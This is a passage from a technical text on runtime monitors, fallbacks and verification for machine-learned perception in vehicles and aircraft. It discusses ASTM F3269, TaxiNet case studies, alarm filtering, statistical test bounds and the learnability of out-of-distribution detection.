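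Measured per image, the monitor looked good, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. The team then compared whole runs with and without the monitor. Without it, about 15% of runs ended in a collision. The monitor prevented only half of these collisions and reduced the time the car spent moving by 80%.

Availability fell so much because any alarm stopped the car and ended the run. With an availability cost of 0.065, about one image in 15 causes a false alarm. If false alarms were independent, the first would come after about 15 images on average, while a full run lasted 220 images. The same monitor would reduce availability much less if the car slowed down briefly after an alarm instead of stopping.

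A false alarm can also reduce safety. In another of the team's tests, a drone chose an emergency landing zone from a camera image, and its monitor could reject zones that appeared to contain a road or building. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when the team scored each candidate zone separately, but only about a third when they scored the place where the drone would come down. If the monitor rejected every candidate, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was, so wrongly rejecting the only safe zone could bring it down on a road.

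## Responding to an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the vehicle has something safe to do next and enough time to do it. A monitor that correctly detects dense fog one second before a collision at motorway speed cannot prevent the crash. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), runtime assurance needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, "not simply an alarm".

Engineers can find the latest useful moment for an alarm by working backwards from the hazard. The 2017 edition of ASTM's aircraft standard F3269 listed the delays to add up: reading the sensors, reaching a decision, starting the response and completing it. The current edition is *Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021). The table applies the 2017 list to a car travelling at 30 m/s, using invented delays.

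| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The camera and monitor process an image | 0.05 s | 1.5 m |
| The monitor waits for further alarms | 0.17 s | 5 m |
| The brakes build up pressure | 0.2 s | 6 m |
| The car brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² | 5 s | 75 m |

The total stopping distance is about 88 metres, so an alarm that comes 60 metres before an obstacle is too late, however accurate the monitor is. At 15 m/s the distance would be only 25 metres, so slowing down is often a useful early response.

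### Fallbacks in a car and in an aircraft

The mildest response is to discard one result and wait for the next image. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Monitoring of AI Models*, argue that a single wrong result should not lead directly to disaster if the system has no single point of failure. A persistent error is more dangerous because something else may fail while it lasts.

Designers also have to decide how the system should act when the monitor rejects a result. In SMIRK, the car doesn't brake for a discarded detection. An air taxi checking whether a landing pad is clear must instead treat the pad as occupied, because a rejected image is no evidence that it is empty.

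| Response | In a car | In an aircraft | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard one result | Wait for the next image | Wait for the next image | The error may persist |
| Use another source | Radar or a second camera | Satellite position or radio guidance | It may be less precise or fail for the same reason |
| Slow down | Possible on most roads | Possible when taxiing or in a multirotor drone, but an aeroplane needs a minimum flying speed | It doesn't restore perception |
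| Hand over to a person | Driver | Pilot on board or on the ground | People need seconds to understand and act |
| Abort the manoeuvre | Cancel a lane change | Go around or fly to another landing site | It uses up fuel or battery, and the problem may recur |
| Stop | At the roadside, or in the lane if necessary | Only on the ground, though a multirotor can hover for a while | Other traffic may hit a stopped car |

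A car can often stop within seconds, although a stopped car in a motorway lane is itself a hazard. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, so its fallback must work for minutes. The DLR paper *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* suggests that an air taxi that wrongly detects a person on the pad could fly to another site, ask a pilot for help, or hover and look again. It also warns that an attacker who caused false detections at several sites at once could leave the aircraft with nowhere to land.

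Handing over to a person takes the most time. If a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take control, a car at 30 m/s travels 150 metres in that time.

A system can also correct the perception result instead of rejecting it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tested this in the CARLA driving simulator. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 scenarios safely, but with learned perception it completed only 9. Adding a correction module made 33 of the other 45 safe. The module failed in the remaining 12 because the perception errors did not fit its error model, which was built from data. Correction is therefore least reliable for unfamiliar errors, and an alarm for unfamiliar input may indicate such errors.

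A fallback can also create new dangers. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) give the example of a delivery drone that responds to an alarm by landing, and comes down in trees or on a road. Their controller continually plans both a normal route, which uses the perception system to pursue the task, and a fallback route, which reaches a safe state, such as standing in a field, without using that system. It changes the normal route only as much as needed to ensure that the drone always has a safe fallback.

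Researchers tested a monitor that triggers a fallback on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. When rain began, the perception system's estimates quickly became so poor that, without the fallback, the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs shown. With the monitor, the aircraft braked to a stop after an alarm. More than 80% of the runs that triggered the fallback would otherwise have failed, and the false-alarm rate was close to zero. However, the researchers set the alarm threshold using examples of the new conditions, so these rates don't apply to untested conditions.

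### The architecture of ASTM F3269

The ASTM F3269 standard describes a five-part architecture for connecting a monitor to a fallback. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of the group that wrote the current edition, explain it in their paper *ASTM F3269*.

1. The **complex function** does the normal work. It can be any function that lacks the usual assurance evidence, such as a neural network.
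2. The **input manager** checks the data that the other safety parts will use, for example by comparing independent measurements.
3. The **safety monitor** watches the complex function, the aircraft's behaviour, or both.
4. The **switch** passes on the output of either the complex function or a recovery function, as the monitor directs.
5. The **recovery function** keeps the aircraft safe, though it may perform less well. A human pilot can take this role.

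There must be evidence that everything except the complex function works. This idea is called the simplex architecture, which control engineers proposed in 1998 to protect against faults in complex software by using simple software. Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024) at NASA describe a formal verification of the architecture, which is possible because the switching logic is much simpler than the function it guards.

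The standard grew out of monitors for an aircraft's flight path. According to NASA, the ASTM working group wanted to capture an approach the agency had developed for small drones, with functions for avoiding the ground, staying inside a permitted area and making forced landings. This is probably why the standard emphasises outputs and behaviour. To prevent a collision with the ground, a monitor can compare the predicted flight path with a terrain map. This check doesn't depend on how the autopilot calculated the path, so engineers can replace the autopilot without redesigning the monitor.

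Monitoring outputs and behaviour works less well for perception. If the detector misses a person on the pad, both its output ("no person on the pad") and the aircraft's descent look normal, so the monitor might find nothing wrong until the aircraft lands on someone. DLR therefore extended the architecture to the inputs of the complex function by letting its ODD and image monitors control the switch. The system can then reject a detection even if it looks plausible.

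Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a coverage rule for both kinds of monitor. Every operating point needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to add it or prohibit operation at that point. For example, a drone whose only recovery function is a parachute meets the rule over an empty field but not over a crowd, even if its monitor works perfectly.

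### Keeping a taxiing aircraft on the runway

Several teams have applied this architecture to TaxiNet and similar networks, which help steer an aircraft along a runway. The network takes an image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A simple controller then uses these estimates to steer the aircraft back towards the centreline.

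*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace design with three monitors that estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the neural network. One uses satellite navigation, one finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and one uses motion sensors. A selector chooses the most reliable estimate at each moment, and a contingency manager then commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops.

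An input monitor can help restore operation as well as interrupt it. A fourth monitor, which checks whether the image is representative of the training data, lets the aircraft resume after slowing or halting, while the other three protect it from leaving the runway.

To provoke errors, Cofer's team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These individual demonstrations don't provide a failure rate. They also depend on satellite navigation to check the network's output, and a pedestrian detector has no such reference. More generally, Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

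*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, uses simulated runs to find when a similar taxiing network fails and turns the results into rules for a monitor. A later study by He and Schumann, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, adds a second network. If the active network is unsuitable for the conditions, the monitor switches to the other one, or to the conventional fallback if neither is suitable. The monitor reads its signals once a second, and its rules cover inputs, outputs and the aircraft's behaviour.

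| Rule | What it checks |
|---|---|
| An aircraft on the right of the runway must not keep pointing further right | Aircraft behaviour |
| The network's estimates must not freeze or jump | Output |
| The system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30 | Operating conditions |
| Brightness and blur must stay within limits | Image quality |
| If dirt covers certain parts of the image, the second network takes over | Camera fault |
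| The monitor must not switch back and forth too often | The switch |

The time limit came from a network trained only on images from 9 a.m. The network worked best around noon and got worse after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway. The limit therefore still allows half an hour of declining performance. It is also only an indirect check for the shadow, because the shadow's position depends on the season and the runway's direction, and there may be no shadow on a cloudy day.

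The researchers simulated dirt on the lens by placing a black square at different points in the image. In most places it did little harm, but it was dangerous near the horizon and near the front wheel. One network performed better overall, but the other was less sensitive to dirt. A map of the dangerous areas lets the monitor switch networks only when dirt covers one of them. The two studies show how to derive precise rules from test results, but they don't measure how many runway departures the switching would prevent.

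Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, calculated the positions from which TaxiNet would eventually steer the aircraft off the runway, and trained a monitor to recognize images from those positions. A large perception error need not cause an alarm if the aircraft can correct it in time. On an alarm, the aircraft slows down, and it stops if the alarms continue. The monitor reduces the system's processing rate from 33 images a second to 25.

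### Waiting for several alarms

A designer can avoid reacting to every isolated false alarm by requiring, say, three alarms in five images before the system responds. At 30 images per second, five images take 167 milliseconds, and a car at 30 m/s travels 5 metres in that time. If the monitor raises an alarm on each of the first three images, the wait is at most 100 milliseconds, or 3 metres of travel.

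Suppose each image has a probability p of causing a false alarm, independently of the others. The probability of at least three in a given set of five is

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If p is 1%, P is about 1 in 100,000. The monitor would still raise about 1,080 false alarms an hour on single images, but only about one set of five images an hour would contain three false alarms.

The same filter can suppress real alarms. If the monitor detects 95% of bad images, at least three of the first five will raise an alarm 99.9% of the time. If it detects only 30%, this happens just 16% of the time, although at least one of the five will raise an alarm 83% of the time. The filter therefore suits a monitor that already detects most bad images.

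These figures assume independent images, but false alarms can come in bursts because consecutive images show nearly the same scene. If 10% of the 1,080 false alarms came in bursts of 15 images, there would be about seven bursts an hour. Each would pass the filter, so the car would react to false alarms several times as often as the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues deal with this by setting their threshold on whole runs rather than on separate images. A developer without enough complete runs can at least apply the filter to recorded drives and count how often the vehicle would have reacted.

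How long a filter can wait before raising an alarm depends on the vehicle's speed and the space available. One of He and colleagues' rules raises an alarm when a heading error of more than ten degrees persists for ten seconds. At the system's maximum speed of 5 m/s, the aircraft could drift 8.7 metres sideways in that time, and it must stay within 12 metres of the centreline. The rule leaves enough room if the aircraft starts near the centreline, but not if it is already five metres to one side.

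### Returning control to the ML component

If a monitor uses the same limit to switch the component off and back on, small fluctuations around that limit can make the system alternate rapidly between the component and the fallback. A drone flying at its 50-metre altitude limit could do this whenever the altitude reading changed by a few centimetres. Engineers call this chattering, and it can cause jerky movements and confuse anyone watching.

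The usual remedy is two limits. The drone might reject detections above 50 metres and accept them again only below 45. The heading rule from He and colleagues starts its timer at ten degrees and stops it at eight. A minimum time between switches also helps. The "soft" switch from He and Schumann phases one component out to avoid a sudden change in steering.

Designers also have to decide whether the component may resume control after an alarm. The 2017 edition of F3269 distinguished temporary recovery, after which the complex function resumes control, from terminal recovery, which lasts until the end of the flight. It also suggested that repeated recoveries in one flight may indicate that the complex function is not working properly. DLR notes that permanently disabling a component after one alarm could make it unavailable much of the time, unless the backup can do the job nearly as well.

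The right condition for returning to normal control depends on how severe the response was. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), an earlier version of Chakraborty and colleagues' study, the aircraft returns to normal control after a single acceptable image. This may be reasonable when the fallback only reduces taxiing speed. After an aborted landing, a designer would want stronger evidence, such as several seconds of accepted images and agreement with another sensor, before letting the component guide a new approach.

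### Warnings that people will act on

Warning limits inside the ODD help only if they leave the pilot or the recovery function enough time to act. If the DLR drone climbs at 3 m/s, it goes from its 45-metre warning limit to its 50-metre limit in 1.7 seconds, which is enough for an automatic switch but hardly enough for a person. A pilot who needs ten seconds would need a margin of 30 metres, as much as the drone's whole permitted range. The designer would have to limit the rate of climb or make the response automatic.

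The response can also become stronger in stages. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends progressively restricting the learned component's authority as the system approaches the limits of the conditions covered by evidence. A drone might first slow its climb, then stop climbing, and finally stop using the detector.

People stop paying attention to alarms that are usually false. The 2017 edition of F3269 told manufacturers to minimize unnecessary triggers because they undermine users' confidence. In the previous section's base-rate example, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct, so an operator would learn that ignoring the alarms is almost always right.

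DLR's ground display has a warning light and a count of the images the monitor rejected in the last 30 seconds. At 15 images per second, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would reject about 22 of 450 images even when nothing was wrong. A pilot might come to regard a count of 22 as normal and fail to notice when it rises to 40. The system may work better if it discards single images silently and alerts the pilot only when so many are missing that the pilot must act.

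### Independence and the monitor's assurance level

A monitor is of little use if it fails when the component it checks fails. Suppose a detector is wrong on 1 image in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1% of those errors. The system then accepts a wrong result on 1 image in 100,000. But if 5% of the errors have a cause that also disables the monitor, the monitor misses about 6% of them, and the rate rises to about 1 image in 17,000.

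| What they share | How both can fail | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | It freezes and keeps sending an old, familiar image | Check the time stamp and whether the image changes as the vehicle moves |
| Processor | It crashes or becomes overloaded, so no alarm arrives | Use a separate processor and treat a missing signal from the monitor as an alarm |
| Training data | A wrongly labelled object misleads the detector but looks familiar to the monitor | Use a rule, or a model that other people trained on other data |

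One of Kaakai and Raffi's design principles is that a monitor should not share harmful failures with the perception model it checks. An input monitor cannot be completely independent of the model because both use the same image. Designers can compensate by adding a source of data that doesn't depend on the camera, as Cofer's team did with satellite navigation and motion sensors.

The fallback should also be independent of the system it replaces. The second network in He and Schumann's design may tolerate a speck of dirt that makes the first fail, but both use the same camera and would fail together if it stopped working. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends testing safeguards together as well as individually, because a shared failure can compromise several of them. In NASA drone flights that Ancel (2024) describes, commands for emergency manoeuvres came automatically or through the pilot, independently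 of the autopilot that lacked assurance evidence.

The monitor also needs its own assurance level. Nagarajan and colleagues assign the monitor, switch and recovery function the level that the complex function's job would normally require. If a wrong runway position could destroy the aircraft, all three need level A. The neural network can be supported by less evidence, because safety no longer depends on it alone. The 2021 edition of F3269 leaves the choice of level to the safety assessment. DLR criticizes the standard for giving too little guidance on how this fits into aviation's conventional process for assigning levels.

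This requirement favours simple monitors. Engineers can develop an altitude check to a high level with established methods, but an autoencoder would present the same difficulties as the detector it monitors. A learned monitor that cannot reach the required level can still provide an extra warning, but the designer needs another monitor, or a less critical function, before claiming that the architecture makes the system safe. The same applies to a developer who wants to use a monitor to meet EASA's SRM objectives.

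The safety assessment also has to cover false alarms. If the fallback is itself dangerous, such as an emergency parachute that could bring a drone down on a road, the monitor needs as much evidence against false alarms as against misses.

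## Using the monitor in the verification of a perception component

Verification means showing that a component meets its requirements. For a learned component, most of the evidence applies only to inputs like those the developers tested. A runtime monitor helps extend this evidence to the vehicle in operation, because it checks whether the inputs still resemble the tested ones. The monitor then becomes part of the safety argument, so developers have to verify it as well.

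### What a test set can show

Developers keep some labelled images out of training and use them to estimate how often the finished network is wrong. If it is wrong on 20 of 10,000 such images, the measured error rate is 0.2%. Another 10,000 images would give a slightly different count, so the true rate could be higher. Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the measured rate R̂ and the true rate R:

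P(|R̂ − R| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

For n = 10,000 images, the gap is less than 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. The inequality is loose here because it must hold for every possible error rate. A calculation designed for small counts gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the true rate.

Both calculations assume that the test images are independent and that new inputs come from the same source as those images. If developers test a detector on German streets and a customer uses it in India, the bound of 0.3% no longer applies, however many German images the test included.

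In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) base an argument for runtime monitoring on this premise. The report comes from a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software. Their first CoDANN report, published in 2020, introduced the W-shaped development process. The second project ended in 2021 and examined a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft. Its conclusions are not binding. Cima and colleagues argue, as EASA's Concept Paper does, that the error bound holds in operation only while the premise does, so the system needs a monitor to check the premise. Their version of the premise is that the developers' images and the inputs in operation are all independent samples from the same operational space, which is the set of inputs the system may receive and how likely each one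 is.

The monitor's output is uncertain too. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values, too many for standard statistical tests, so a monitor reduces the image to a few numbers, such as its brightness or an autoencoder's compressed version. If these numbers are unlike those of the training images, the image is unfamiliar, but an unfamiliar image can also produce ordinary numbers. In an example from Cima and colleagues, software brightens a dark image to a standard level. The image then passes the brightness check, although it may contain less detail than one taken in good light.

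A monitor also can't correct a badly chosen operational space. In a well-known but possibly invented story, developers trained a network to recognize tanks, but it learned to distinguish times of day instead, because the photographs with tanks were taken at a different time of day from those without. Test images from the same collection would have the same flaw, so the network would score well. A monitor fitted to the collection would probably accept a tank photographed in the light of the tank-free images, since both the tank and the light are familiar. Cima and colleagues recommend checking which parts of an image the network relies on, as an extra test of the data. In their example, a network labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included a helicopter whose rotor rests on a cone-shaped mast.

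### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification covers every input in a defined set, not just the inputs that developers test. The user supplies a network, the set of permitted inputs and a condition on the output. A program called a verifier then proves that the condition always holds, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

Suppose a tiny network receives a number x between −1 and 1. It computes h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and outputs y = h₁ + h₂. A verifier must prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each hidden value lies between 0 and 1, but adding their upper bounds only shows that y is at most 2. The verifier therefore splits the problem at zero. h₁ is 0 when x ≤ 0, and h₂ is 0 when x ≥ 0, so y is at most 1 in both cases and the proof is complete.

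Larger networks need many more splits. If 20 neurons can each be on or off, there are up to 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. Modern verifiers calculate tighter bounds to avoid most of the splitting, but the number of splits still grows exponentially in the worst case.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes an early success in which the verifier Reluplex proved ten properties of networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. These networks have only five inputs and 300 hidden neurons each. For larger networks, Reluplex needs so much computation that it can verify properties only over small regions of the input space.

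The annual competition VNN-COMP gives an idea of what neural-network verifiers now attempt. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. The networks included ACAS Xu, classifiers for small photographs, and VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Each set had a time limit of at most six hours, which allows an average of 3.6 minutes per problem in a set of 100. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. Verifiers can contain errors, so a developer who relies on a proof also needs evidence that the verifier is sound.

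There is no single limit on network size, because the difficulty also depends on the property and on how many inputs it covers. For an image classifier, the usual property is local robustness, meaning that changing each pixel of a particular image by at most ε cannot change the answer. A proof for one image and a tiny ε can be feasible for a network that is far too large for a proof about all road scenes. The methods are also improving. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong et al., 2025) presents a method that divides a problem into smaller ones. On 7 networks and 140 properties, it verified nearly seven times as many problems as leading verifiers.

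Small pixel changes are a poor model of how an image changes when a vehicle's camera moves. If the camera turns slightly, the edge of a white runway marking moves and some pixels change from black to white. A limit on pixel changes that allowed this would allow every possible image, and no useful network could pass. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) model the camera's movement instead. They calculate how each pixel's value can vary as the camera turns or shifts, enclose that variation between straight-line bounds, and pass the bounds to a verifier. The method suits flat objects such as runways and road signs, and it assumes that nothing blocks the view as the camera moves. They used it to show that a runway classifier and some of the competition's networks are vulnerable to camera movement.

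A proof of this kind is conditional, like a test result, so it matters whether a monitor can check the condition.

| Proven property | Inputs the proof covers | Can a monitor check the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| A collision-avoidance network never gives a certain dangerous instruction | Ranges of five measurements | Yes, with simple range checks |
| Small pixel changes don't alter the answer | Images almost identical to one test image | Yes, but new images will almost never meet it |
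| Small camera rotations don't alter the answer | One test image, seen from slightly different angles | It can check the angle, but not whether the scene is the same |

Perception mostly falls into the last two rows. Developers can prove robustness around thousands of test images and still have no proof about the next image from the camera. Nobody can write a complete specification of a pedestrian, so the proofs establish that the network's answer is stable around images with known labels, not that it recognizes pedestrians in general. The proofs help developers find weaknesses before release and support claims about specific disturbances.

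A proof about the network alone also doesn't cover what the vehicle does with the network's output. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a separate competition for verifying a network together with the system it controls. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes two teams working on aircraft landing. One applied formal verification to networks that locate points on the runway, and the other added a runtime monitor to a similar system. Formal verification and runtime monitoring address different errors, so a developer could use both.

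### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The chance that the system acts on a wrong output has a familiar part and an unfamiliar part. Let u be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Let a be the share of inputs that the monitor accepts and e the error rate among accepted inputs, with F for familiar and U for unfamiliar. Then

P(wrong and accepted) = (1 − u) × a_F × e_F + u × a_U × e_U.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and that the detector misreads 50% of unfamiliar inputs and 0.2% of familiar ones. The monitor accepts 10% of unfamiliar inputs and 99% of familiar ones. Within each group, it is no more likely to reject a wrong output than a right one.

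| System | Familiar part | Unfamiliar part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.001998 | 0.000500 | 0.0025 |
| With the monitor | 0.001978 | 0.000050 | 0.0020 |
| With a monitor that rejects every unfamiliar input | 0.001978 | 0 | 0.0020 |
| With the original monitor and half the error rate on familiar inputs | 0.000989 | 0.000050 | 0.0010 |

The monitor removes 90% of the errors on unfamiliar inputs but only about a fifth of all errors. A perfect monitor would remove few of the remaining errors, while halving the detector's error rate on familiar inputs would remove nearly half of them.

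The result depends heavily on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If they made up 5% of all inputs, the total would be 0.027 without the monitor and 0.0044 with it. Without a monitor, the two parts are equal when about 0.4% of inputs are unfamiliar. A developer therefore needs an estimate of u before deciding whether to work on the monitor or the detector.

The evidence for the five numbers varies in quality. The detector's error rate on familiar inputs comes from the test set, and the monitor's acceptance rate for them comes from recorded drives or flights. The detector's error rate on unfamiliar inputs is much harder to know, so a cautious developer can assume that it gets all of them wrong. In the example, this assumption raises the unfamiliar part from 0.00005 to 0.0001. The other two numbers are the frequency of unfamiliar inputs and the share of them that the monitor accepts, and both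 concern inputs that the developers may never have encountered.

### From a safety target to an error rate per image

An error rate per image is meaningful only in relation to the errors the whole system is allowed to make. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a per-image error rate from an aircraft's safety target. The example is a system that warns pilots if they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Pilots watch for these signs anyway, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure.

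1. A minor failure may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. The safety assessment divides this allowance among the possible causes. Missed signs get 4 in 10,000 per flight, which Pai halves to 2 in 10,000 because an average flight passes two signs.
3. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign. The system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so 7 or more misses mean no warning.
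4. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the probability of no warning is

P = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. P reaches the target of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which gives a P of about 5 in 100,000.

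Pai then uses Hoeffding's inequality to find how many test images developers need. They need 26,393 independent images for the measured miss rate to have at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of differing from the true rate by more than 1.2 percentage points. Halving the permitted difference would quadruple that number.

The network is allowed to miss a sign in one image out of ten because it has 12 images in which to detect it. But successive images of a sign are alike, so the misses are not independent. If the network missed the same signs in all 12 images, a miss rate of 0.1 per image would mean missing one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges the dependence but defends the formula as a way to set requirements that developers must then verify with realistic image sequences. This is reasonable if the tests count missed signs as well as missed images, because a network could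 meet the requirement for single images and still fail the safety target.

Persistent errors can also make unfamiliar inputs a larger source of failures than familiar ones. Suppose, using the invented rates from the previous example, that the network has a 0.2% chance of missing a familiar sign in each image and that these errors are independent. The chance of 7 or more misses in 12 images is then about 1 in 10¹⁶. Suppose also that an unfamiliar sign looks equally strange in all 12 images, so the network and the monitor each give the same result every time. The chance that a sign is unfamiliar, accepted and missed is then 0.1% × 10% × 50%, or 1 in 20,000. Unfamiliar signs would therefore account for practically all the missed signs, although they caused only a fortieth of the errors per image.

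Real errors on familiar inputs are neither fully independent of one another nor complete repeats. Cima and colleagues similarly distinguish an isolated error, which may vanish in the next image, from a weakness in conditions with little training data, which produces a run of errors. They recommend measuring the error rate separately for different parts of the operational space, because a good average can hide such a weakness.

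Pai's calculation assumes that every input comes from the ODD and is distributed as the developers expected. Pai makes the pre-processing or the system's architecture responsible for ensuring this, and an input monitor could do it there.

### Testing the monitor

Developers can test a rule such as an altitude limit much like other software, but a learned monitor requires statistics. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−mn). Setting this to 5% gives mn = −ln 0.05, or about 3. So if a monitor catches all n unfamiliar inputs in a test, developers can be 95% confident that

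m ≤ 3/n.

| Independent trials without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% |

A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so 300 trials with one miss support a limit of 1.6% rather than 1%. The same rule applies to whole systems. To show that Pai's system misses no more than 2 signs in 10,000, developers would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign.

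As in the earlier example of fog, the limit covers only the kinds of unfamiliar input tested. Thirty successful trials would be enough to support the 10% acceptance rate in the calculation above only if the developers drew them at random from the unfamiliar inputs the vehicle will meet, and nobody can draw such a sample before release. The test of the monitor therefore depends on the same kind of assumption as the test of the detector, and so would the test of a second monitor added to check the first.

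An overall miss rate for unfamiliar inputs depends on an assumption about how often each kind occurs. Suppose the only kinds are fog and strange objects, and a monitor misses 1% of the fog inputs and 60% of the strange objects. If fog makes up 90% of unfamiliar inputs, the overall miss rate is 6.9%, but if the two kinds are equally common, it is 30.5%. A developer can avoid this assumption by making a separate claim for each kind, such as "the monitor misses at most 1% of inputs with dense fog", and can list the kinds for which there is no evidence.

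### What a monitor cannot learn from familiar data

Better algorithms cannot entirely remove this limitation. Fang, Li and colleagues proved this in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They consider an algorithm that receives only familiar examples and has to produce a detector that both classifies familiar inputs and rejects unfamiliar ones. They call the task learnable if the detector's expected error approaches the lowest achievable value as the number of examples grows, at a rate that holds for every situation under consideration. Their error measure resembles the sum above:

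R = (1 − α) × R_in + α × R_out.

R_in is the error on familiar inputs, including wrongly rejected ones, R_out is the error on unfamiliar inputs, and α is the weight given to unfamiliar inputs.

If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can take any form, no method that has a real choice of detectors can learn to tell them apart. One reason is that the two can overlap. For example, a blurred shape could be either a pedestrian or a scarecrow. Accepting the image causes fewer errors if scarecrows are rare, but rejecting it causes fewer if they are common. The training images contain no scarecrows, so the method cannot learn from them which choice is better.

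Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. Suppose all the training images come from altitudes of 20 and 40 metres. Images from 30 metres might be part of normal operation that the training sample missed, or they might be unfamiliar. The training data fit both situations, so whatever the algorithm decides will be wrong in one of them. Fang and colleagues proved an impossibility result of this kind for methods that meet certain conditions, as ordinary neural networks generally do.

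Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that a lack of overlap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data is not enough to make detection learnable, even when the number of examples needed may differ from one situation to another. Changing the score doesn't help much either, since Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar results for the area under the ROC curve in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

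Both teams also found conditions under which detection is learnable. The most useful in practice is a gap, where every unfamiliar input is at least some fixed distance from every familiar one. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that if the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size, developers can calculate in advance how many examples they need. A picture of clothing shown to a digit classifier may satisfy the gap condition, but a scarecrow beside a road probably doesn't.

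Fang and colleagues also proved that detection without overlap is learnable for suitable neural networks if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but this is little help because there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible greyscale images of just 28 by 28 pixels, and the theorem doesn't guarantee good results from a training set of realistic size.

These theorems show that a monitor trained only on familiar images cannot, in general, be guaranteed to detect every unfamiliar input. Such a monitor could still work well for fog, or for objects very different from those in the training images, and the theorems don't apply to checks that use other knowledge. In the altitude example, engineers can settle the question by writing 20 to 40 metres into the ODD and measuring the altitude. Engineers should therefore state in the safety argument which unfamiliar inputs it covers and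 which assumption or measurement supports each claim.

### The monitor's place in the safety case

The safety case brings these pieces of evidence together. For a perception component with an input monitor, its main claims could be as follows.

| Claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The component is accurate enough on familiar inputs | Held-out test images, robustness proofs | A good average can hide weak conditions |
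| The monitor rejects unfamiliar inputs | Tests for each kind, range checks for the ODD | There is no evidence for untested kinds |
| The vehicle remains safe after a rejection | Tests of the fallback, analysis of shared faults | Frequent false alarms may make the fallback routine |
| The remaining errors are rare enough | The sum of the familiar and unfamiliar parts, tests of complete drives or approaches | Nobody knows the frequency of unfamiliar inputs exactly |

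A monitor can also reduce the severity of a failure. In their hazard assessment for the system that warns pilots of other aircraft, Cima and colleagues classify wrong guidance as minor if the system alerts the crew to the problem. If the crew don't know, they classify it as major, or as hazardous when another aircraft is a threat. A monitor that alerts the crew to an otherwise hidden error can therefore reduce its severity from hazardous to minor, provided the crew are ready to look for traffic themselves.

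The benefit largely disappears when there is no crew to take over. For an autonomous aircraft, Cima and colleagues classify the loss of traffic alerts as hazardous when another aircraft is a threat, even if the system reports the loss. A monitor still helps to trigger a fallback, but the designer can't assume that an alarm makes the failure minor.

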